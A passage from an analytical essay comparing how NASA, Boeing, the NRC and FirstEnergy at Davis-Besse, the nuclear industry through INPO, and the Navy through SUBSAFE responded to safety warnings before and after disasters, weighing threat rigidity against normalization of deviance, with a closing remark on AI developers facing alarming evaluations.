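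The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) connects that choice to the schedule. NASA's leaders had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left.

Columbia was the second of those two flights. Foam from the same spot hit its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003. Analysts saw the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, so they asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. By that afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, senior managers had concluded that it was not a safety problem and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers did so anyway.

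The engineers assessing the foam strike on Columbia used a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, but the engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage from small objects and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. To judge the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, they extrapolated from tests with ice. They knew better pictures would reduce the uncertainty, and on 21 January the team assessing the debris agreed to request them. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his engineering managers to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" A manager at a contractor made a similar request by phone that day.

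On 22 January, Hale contacted a military representative, and officers began planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then called several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She did not call the engineers who were analyzing the strike. Nobody she asked claimed a requirement, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which was hard to do without first seeing the damage. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible." He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

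Ham had already told her team on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight, which made pictures seem pointless. She was helping to manage the next launch, so she wanted to know whether NASA had been right to keep flying after the October strike. That day she wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis in a room so full that people lined the hallway. They stressed its uncertainties but concluded that it did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager summarized it aloud for Ham's team without the charts, though he did say that there was a lot of uncertainty. When Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, he said yes. The official minutes did not mention the strike. Mission Control had already told the crew that the strike was "not even worth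 mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it.

On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed Columbia. NASA engineers later concluded that Ham's assumption had probably been wrong. If managers had learned of the damage within the first week and everything had then gone right, staff working around the clock could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew ran out of supplies to clean their air.

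Senior managers kept control of the photographs but exercised hardly any over the analysis. No manager directed the debris team, and Ham's team met five times in sixteen days, although the rules called for daily meetings. Analysts initially emailed video of the strike to hundreds of people, but less information reached senior managers. Managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist who thought the damage would be minor but was not an expert on the carbon panels. They also declined to shift resources. One participant wrote in notes that the program "didn't want to spend the resources" on pictures, though the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no sign that anyone had asked what the pictures would cost. Managers followed their usual routine and treated the strike as something to repair after landing.

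### Rigidity or habit

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, offered a different explanation of Challenger, "normalization of deviance," which is the gradual acceptance of repeated warning signs as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers found damage, worked out the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Each safe landing made it harder to argue that further damage was alarming.

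Vaughan disagreed with the Presidential Commission and concluded that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed rule violations had turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules." If she is right, the accident could have happened without anyone at NASA feeling threatened.

This makes the two theories hard to tell apart. The managers' refusal of the photographs closely fits threat rigidity, but it would also make sense if they sincerely believed that foam was harmless. Which explanation is right depends on whether the managers were alarmed, and about what.

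NASA's managers mostly weren't worried about the danger to Columbia. They skipped daily meetings and dismissed the foam strike before anyone had analyzed it, which people who feared for the crew would not have done. The evidence from Challenger is similar. Marshall had stopped reporting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and even after the accident Mulloy maintained that the dispute was for his level of management to settle and that it had done so. Hardy testified that the teleconference resembled many earlier discussions, although he had an obvious reason to remember it that way.

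An earlier flight also supports Vaughan's explanation. In December 1988, on the second mission after the Challenger accident, debris struck Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. NASA had good reason to be frightened then, yet it looked for more information. It didn't do so fourteen years later, when debris struck Columbia and the fear had presumably faded. This is only one comparison, and Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, but the difference is the opposite of what threat rigidity predicts.

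The theory fits the events better if the threat was to the schedule or the contract. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer." They faced outside pressure, shut out the dissenters and presented a united front, much as the 1981 paper predicts. But a desire to protect revenue would also explain this behavior, so the reversal doesn't show that stress impaired the managers' thinking. Before the loss of Columbia, one worker wondered whether missing the Node 2 date would mean "the end of NASA." Ham's emails show that she was thinking about the next launch while the damaged shuttle was in orbit.

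Some evidence conflicts with Vaughan's account, which Astronomy magazine summarizes as saying that NASA followed every prescribed procedure. Aldrich testified that the program's requirements clearly called for critical problems to be reported to him, and Lund and Boisjoly said that the normal burden of proof had been reversed. NASA also broke with its own practice when it decided not to class the October 2002 foam loss as an anomaly. These departures made it easier to keep flying on time, so schedule pressure probably contributed as well as habit. They are also hard to reconcile with threat rigidity, since a rigid organization should have kept to its procedures.

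On balance, normalization explains more of what happened at NASA than threat rigidity does. Threat rigidity is most plausible for the half hour in which Thiokol's managers changed their minds. The emails and logs are stronger evidence for normalization than the Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan, which adds little because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history.

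### What NASA changed after 2003

NASA reorganized its safety staff after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety personnel still often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. When a colleague asked about photographing Columbia in orbit in 2003, the agency's top safety official deferred to the shuttle managers.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority inside the agency that could refuse or stop work on safety grounds and would not answer to the managers responsible for schedule. It would set the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly. Under such rules, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself, and Ham's colleagues could not have downgraded the October foam loss.

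NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Later it spread the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff at its centers, who could take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. In 2003 it opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses of other programs' problems. Any employee can bring them a concern, so someone in Rocha's position would no longer depend on the managers who had turned him down. The center can give advice but cannot stop a launch.

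Evidence on whether the changes worked is mixed. BTW Media reports that an independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The next shuttle flight, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights for a year. All 22 flights between the Columbia accident and the shuttle's retirement in 2011 returned safely, but even at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that would have been about two in three.

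In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because they wanted other foam parts on the tank redesigned. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal because they thought the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the flight returned safely. Unlike in 1986 and 2003, the objection reached the head of the agency and everyone involved knew of it. But Griffin, who made the decision, was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired.

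NASA staff continued to treat some warning signs as normal after the reforms. In July 2013, water leaked into astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk and covered his nose, and he had to return to the airlock almost blind. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, but the team had blamed a drink bag without investigating further. NASA's inquiry found that staff had come to see small amounts of water in a helmet as normal and had been reluctant to request crew time that could be used for science.

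## Boeing after the first 737 MAX crash

Boeing, unlike NASA, was racing a commercial rival. It developed the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Other MAX planes kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people. In the nineteen weeks between the crashes, Boeing had strong evidence that the MAX was dangerous.

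The main source is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on the accident investigations and on records of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen interviews. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for some caution about its conclusions, but much of its evidence consists of emails, bulletins and letters written at the time.

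### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb, and do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. To stop it permanently, the pilots had to use two switches to cut electrical power to the tail surface. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the tail surface at low speeds without repeating its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

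### What Boeing staff knew before October 2018

In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing staff recorded the episode in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who were authorized to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf knew about it. The committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule had required it to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS, he had not known about the slow reaction, the system's reliance on one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

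Other staff had asked about the dangers of MCAS before the crash. In 2015 an authorized employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead it. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against the pilot on a test flight, an authorized employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot might fight the software and gradually end up with the plane badly out of balance. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought it.

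Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In 2013, staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." In 2016, hours after its managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

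Boeing also knew from August 2017 that a cockpit alert meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. It put off the repair until 2020. Staff drafted a notice to airlines, but Boeing never sent it.

### What Boeing told pilots and airlines

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin. It described how a faulty sensor could make the nose drop repeatedly and directed crews to an existing emergency checklist, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Its staff had named MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told the committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that an MCAS failure looked different in the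 cockpit from the problem the checklist was written for, so pilots would be slower to recognize it.

Many airlines asked for more information, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a description of MCAS. Most MAX crews had not heard of it before. On 27 November, Boeing officials met leaders of the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said that the trained pilot was part of the system. He expected the fix to take "maybe six weeks-ish." A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known MCAS was on the airplane.

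The FAA had the power to ground the planes in the United States. House committee staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the agency had decided that the repair could wait while the MAX flew. "Yes, we did," he answered. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes between the two crashes, and it didn't slow production until April 2019. It remains unclear who at Boeing favored carrying on and whether anyone objected. The committee quotes what Boeing sent to outsiders during these months, but it quotes no internal debate about grounding the fleet.

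### The regulator's estimate of future crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. FlightGlobal reported the estimate a year later, when the House committee released the document. The staff assumed a future fleet of 4,800 planes, and the predicted crashes would have killed more than 2,900 people. The committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, well beyond the six weeks Boeing had mentioned to the pilots.

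The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker case for grounding the MAX at once than it seems, because most of the crashes would have involved planes that Boeing had not yet built. Fewer than 400 were flying, and if the risk is spread evenly over all flights, the same estimate implies only a few percent chance of another crash before July.

Even that low figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly. Assuming that one in ten would fail would have made the estimated risk about ten times higher. Two crews had already faced the fault on the Lion Air plane. The first regained control because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem, and the second crashed the next day. Boeing's 2012 simulator result also gave reason to doubt the assumption, but the FAA apparently didn't have that result.

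Dickson defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019. The agency had believed its emergency directive was enough, Aerospace America reported. Dickson also testified that the cause of the crash had been uncertain. He later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time it issued the directive, it had decided to require a redesign. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the FAA would not tell the committee who else had known of it. In 2022, an expert committee of the National Academies of Sciences recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method, but the agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the experts, according to The Columbian.

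Meanwhile, Boeing was still arguing about training. In a briefing on 17 December it told the FAA that it had not reassessed possible failures after the 2016 redesign and had never tested some of them in a simulator. It maintained that neither omission broke any rule. On 30 January it proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS, a lower level of training than the computer course it had proposed for the MAX in 2016. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulator tests set for 13 March, but warned that the software change might not qualify. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed three days before the tests. By 13 March, China, the European Union and others had grounded the MAX. That day Boeing showed the FAA how closely the two crashed flights resembled each other, and the FAA grounded the plane too.

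### Control, information, resources and routines

There is little evidence that control became more centralized. At the FAA it seems to have become less so, since Bahrami said he had relied on his team and could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. At Boeing, responsibility had been spread out for years. Teal, for example, signed off on design decisions but did not supervise any of the engineers who made them.

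Boeing shared little information before the crash. It shared more afterwards, but slowly and mostly because outsiders asked. Airlines received a description of MCAS within two weeks, and the FAA learned about the broken alert and began its first detailed review of the software. But there is no record that Boeing passed on the simulator result.

Boeing shifted only some of its resources after the first crash. According to Bahrami, work on new software began right away, but the factory kept building planes with the old version. Boeing's routine changed least, since both before and after the crash it treated pilots as the backup if MCAS failed and tried to keep their training short. Gilbert found a similar difference between resources and routines at newspapers.

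### Incentives or rigidity

The timing counts against threat rigidity as an explanation. Boeing removed MCAS from the manual in 2016 and had been trying to avoid simulator training since early in the program, so the 2018 crash cannot have caused either decision. Competition from Airbus was an earlier threat, but the Southwest contract and the cost of a longer certification explain the same conduct without invoking stress. Staff may also have gradually come to accept warnings, as NASA did with foam strikes, since they copied the "catastrophic" result into one document after another.

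Concern about legal liability could explain some of Boeing's behavior after the crash. A bulletin that named MCAS might have looked like an admission that Boeing's software was at fault. The December briefing, which listed a series of omissions, each with a denial that it was a violation, reads like preparation for a dispute. This is an inference, because the committee quotes no legal advice from those weeks.

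Money explains less well why Boeing risked a second crash. The grounding that followed that crash was still in force eighteen months later, and Boeing had to stop production for several months. Even a company that cared only about profit had good reason to find out quickly whether ordinary crews could handle a false activation while several alarms were going off. The committee mentions no such test between the crashes. Threat rigidity would explain the lack of a test, because Boeing had designed the plane on the belief that pilots would cope and may have held on to that belief under pressure.

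Overconfidence would also explain the missing test. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off." Errors at the airline made that easier to believe. A mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and the previous crew had not reported how they regained control. Managers who blamed the airline may not have seen their own software as a threat. Boeing's internal messages from November 2018 could show whether they felt threatened. Without those messages, cost and certification incentives explain most of the case, and threat rigidity is a possible explanation for the missing test.

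### Whether the reforms held

After the second crash, Boeing set up a permanent safety committee on its board and a new organization to review product safety. It had engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer, and it expanded its anonymous system for reporting safety concerns. These changes gave staff more ways to take a problem to someone above the managers of a particular plane.

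In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, labor unions and other aerospace companies. It held more than 250 interviews, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Its February 2024 report described a "disconnect" between senior management and workers (Koenig, 2024). Employees who checked planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to safety procedures had confused staff. Isidore and Wallace (2024) reported in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* that the panel found no "objective evidence" of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions.

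On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) notes that the panel had begun its review earlier and was not asked to investigate that or any other incident. Its criticisms were therefore not just a reaction to the accident. They were also similar to the results of a survey Boeing ran in 2016 among the employees authorized to act for the FAA, in which 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Boeing had changed its reporting lines since then, but some of the people who checked its planes were still afraid to speak up.

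## Nuclear power and submarines: a missed warning and two reforms

Investigators documented the decisions at NASA and Boeing in detail because 360 people died. Commissions of inquiry rarely examine organizations that heed a warning, or that ignore one and avoid an accident. A collection of disasters will therefore include many ignored warnings, however often organizations ignore warnings in general. Such a collection can help explain how rigidity works, but it can't be used to estimate how common rigidity is.

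Including the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio partly corrects for this bias, because a missed warning there nearly caused an accident but hurt nobody. The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island and the US Navy after the loss of the submarine Thresher both became more open under threat. Including these two cases introduces another bias, because people tend to write about reforms that lasted.

### An inspection that could wait

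At Davis-Besse, a steel lid more than six inches thick covers the reactor vessel, and 69 nozzles pass through it, most of them for control rods. The water inside is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose its coolant through the hole.

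In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the 12 plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) reports that staff had picked the date for convenience, to give plants time to book scarce specialists and equipment. When aides to the NRC's commissioners later asked why 5 January would be worse than 31 December, the staff had no good answer.

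By November, ten of the 12 plants had inspected or agreed to shut down in time, and the NRC had given an eleventh a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay its inspection until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. It argued that earlier inspections and its own analysis showed the plant was safe. It also told officials about the cost of an extra shutdown, the winter electricity supply and the radiation its inspectors would receive. But all six other plants of the same design had found cracks. On 16 November the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down, with a memo calling operation past the deadline without an inspection "unacceptable."

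The NRC never issued the order. On 27 November a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down on 16 February, the earliest date it could get new fuel. Until then, it would run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to respond to any accident.

The next day, 12 to 16 NRC staff met to consider the offer. On a first show of hands, three people wanted to issue the order anyway. The manager in charge then held a second vote on whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. This was an easier question because it was only about whether an accident was probable, while the draft order had rested on a lack of assurance that the plant was safe. Nobody kept minutes or an attendance list, and the NRC did not write down its reasons until a year later.

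The risk analyst Steven Long, one of the three dissenters, described the meeting in a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). He wrote that the managers present opposed the order, the technical reviewers favored it, and the managers outnumbered the reviewers. Long also objected to the use of risk estimates. Engineers had just discovered this kind of cracking in American plants, and they needed inspections to build a reliable model of it. Managers instead used an unreliable model to argue that the inspection wasn't urgent. FirstEnergy's own estimate covered 65 of the 69 nozzles, and the four it left out included the three that turned out to be in the worst condition.

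The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money, and that its staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before they would act. The five commissioners rejected both findings. Their chairman replied for them in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, that the August request had always allowed for a justified delay, and that staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves about safety. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons. The need for proof is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's finding that FirstEnergy's president had told the head of the reactor office that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the NRC phoned and said it was necessary.

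### The hole in the reactor head

The inspection in February found cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was short and shallow, so the staff had been right that a nozzle was unlikely to blow out. Then, on 5 March, a nozzle tipped sideways during repairs. Boric acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the steel beside it. A stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding back the reactor's pressure there, though it was not designed to do so.

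NRC staff had not been looking for corrosion, and Meserve called it unfair to judge their decision by something they did not know. That is a reasonable defense of the people in the November meeting, but it doesn't excuse the plant, where the signs had been accumulating for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes how, from late 1998, boric acid clogged the filters of the leak monitors, and staff who had changed the filters monthly sometimes had to change them daily. In 1999 the filters began to turn reddish brown, and a laboratory identified iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak. Workers cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The cleaning became so routine that an engineer would request the next one as soon as the last was finished.

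Staff had also filmed the reactor head. On the tape from the 2000 refueling, people exclaim at "mountains" of boric acid, much of it the color of rust. They washed off what they could reach in a day, before the head was due back on the reactor. The staff newsletter reported that they had cleaned the head successfully. Quality auditors, who had looked at neither the head nor the tapes, praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence." When FirstEnergy made its case to the NRC in 2001, it showed still pictures of clean nozzles. One former manager said he told the NRC that some deposits remained, but the company's presentations gave no details of their amount or color. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

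The plant had been putting fewer resources into the problem for a decade. Its engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. In 1990, engineers first proposed cutting larger access openings so they could see and clean the whole head, but managers deferred the work at least 11 times. In 2000, the plant disbanded its independent safety engineering group and gave its work to the quality auditors.

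Most of this looks like normalization of deviance, as at NASA. Engineers believed that boric acid on a hot surface would dry out and do little harm, and each restart without trouble seemed to confirm it. They had reason to know better, because in 1998 acid had badly corroded three nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse, and in May 2001 an engineer from the plant gave a talk on the lessons, including that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that FirstEnergy's staff had expected nozzle cracks to appear at older plants first, and that the NRC described their attitude as "can't happen," which suggests they didn't feel threatened.

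Threat rigidity is a more plausible explanation for the company's behavior in the autumn of 2001, when it faced an expensive order and showed its regulator the favorable pictures. But a company protecting its revenue would do the same even if it were not under stress. NRC officials told the Inspector General that they worried about litigation and about the damage a forced shutdown would do to confidence in the industry. Both threatened the agency's standing and may have made the compromise attractive.

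### Rivals who inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company had not passed the warning on to other plants by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, listed this failure to share experience among its main findings.

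Within weeks, the utilities formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct their response, according to the National Academies. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they paid for themselves, though no law required them to create it. In its early prospectus, INPO promised to accredit training programs, hold seminars for executives as well as operators, and take advice from scientists and educators outside the industry.

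INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors work at other utilities, so they know what to look for and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches people work, writes up what it finds and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's president presented these ratings to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting. This put pressure on the head of a badly run plant, whose peers all knew its rating. INPO does not publish the ratings, which makes plant staff more willing to talk but means the public cannot check the inspectors' work.

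Companies rarely let competitors inspect them, but the nuclear utilities had unusual reasons to do so. Devanney, a blogger and severe critic of the NRC, emphasizes the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor owner had to contribute if an accident anywhere cost more than the plant's own insurance covered. He calls this a "suicide pact." Owners owed at most $5 million per reactor at the time, so this liability can't have been the whole reason. Executives also feared that one more accident would turn the public and Congress against all nuclear plants, including well-run ones. Once utilities had joined INPO, the need for insurance kept them in, because a plant outside it would, Devanney notes, find it nearly impossible to get any. Most of the utilities also had local monopolies in 1979, so an inspector from another utility could learn little that would help it take their customers.

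By the industry's own figures, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. Peer pressure also had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticized for years. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. A harsh letter from INPO helped force out the utility's top executives, but only after the NRC had acted. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on having a regulator behind it.

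INPO's system did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC's task force mentions "third-party reviews" that noted the history of leaks and the corroded valve but did not connect them. It does not name the reviewers, and INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily know what its inspectors wrote. One likely reason for the failure is that inspectors from other plants shared the industry's confidence in routine inspections. In 1993 the industry had concluded, and the NRC had agreed, that such inspections would reveal corrosion of a reactor head long before it became dangerous. The plant's good reputation probably also reduced scrutiny. NRC managers had been concentrating on plants they considered worse, and in April 2002, on the day the agency reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety, it also announced that Davis-Besse was among its top performers, as the Union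 of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* recounts.

### What the Navy requires before a submarine dives

The submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and the spray had shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice apparently blocked the air lines. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

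Thresher had also failed a test. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, provided the checks did not delay the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, Thresher could have gone to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

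The Navy created the SUBSAFE program less than two months after the sinking. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that let a crew recover from flooding. Today three separate groups have to agree before the Navy certifies a submarine. The program manager is responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and quality. Technical experts set the standards and decide whether any departure from them is acceptable, so the manager can choose only among options they have approved. A safety and quality office audits the shipyards and the individual submarines. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used SUBSAFE as a model when it proposed that NASA take technical decisions away from shuttle managers.

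Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test that someone else can verify. For a pipe joint, this includes records of where the metal came from, who did the work and how the joint performed under test. If the records are missing, the Navy does not treat the joint as sound, even if a skilled worker made it. The same rule applies to design, materials, construction and testing, and a submarine can lose its certification if a later repair lacks this evidence.

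According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats or happened in wartime. But three submarines sank by accident in the 18 years after the Second World War, and at that rate about ten more would have sunk by now. Better designs must account for part of the difference. In 2005 the San Francisco, a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

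Sullivan said that a review in the mid-1980s found complacency in the program after years of success, and that people had begun to see the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had set up the separate safety office in 1985 as it tried to restore discipline, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the next year added urgency. Audits also missed falsified records for three decades. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel for submarine hulls from 1985 until 2017, according to the US Department of Justice, which announced her guilty plea in 2021.

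### Why the reforms differed from the failure

| Question | Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Utilities after 1979 | Navy after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did control centralize? | Hardly. The NRC official who decided already had the authority. | Partly. Utilities let a shared institute judge them. | Yes, then it divided. Headquarters took over certification and now splits it three ways. |
| Did information narrow? | Yes. The NRC saw selected pictures, and its staff voted on a narrower question. | No, except toward the public. Plants began to share their failures. | No. Builders have to produce evidence they could once omit. |
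| Did resources shift? | Not toward the leak. The plant had been cutting engineers. | Yes, into inspection and training. | Yes, into testing, repairs and audits. |
| Did routines change? | No. Staff kept cleaning filters and coolers. | Yes. | Yes. |

The clearest difference is in who had the burden of proof. At Davis-Besse, people who wanted an inspection had to show that the plant was dangerous, which they couldn't do without the inspection. Thiokol's engineers were in the same position the night before the Challenger launch. SUBSAFE reverses the burden, so a submarine can't operate if evidence of its safety is missing. INPO can't stop a plant from running, but its inspectors can look for problems without the utility first agreeing that it has one.

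The reforms also gave a say to people who gained nothing from keeping to the schedule. An INPO inspector from another utility would not lose a bonus over a shutdown, and might have a lot to lose from a meltdown. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the quality auditors worked for the plant, and the NRC had made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its goals.

Both reforms are some evidence against threat rigidity, because frightened organizations sought more information and changed how they worked. The utilities acted while a presidential commission was investigating them, partly to avoid something worse. The Navy faced less outside pressure of that kind. But the 1981 theory allows for control to loosen when members blame a threat on their own organization, and after Thresher the Navy could hardly blame anyone else.

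But the Navy created SUBSAFE only after 129 people died on Thresher, and the nuclear industry created INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Before the accidents, the Navy sent Thresher to sea despite the ultrasound results, and Babcock & Wilcox failed to warn the plants despite an engineer's memo. AI developers with an alarming evaluation are at that earlier stage, with a warning but no accident, which matters for proposals to copy INPO or SUBSAFE.

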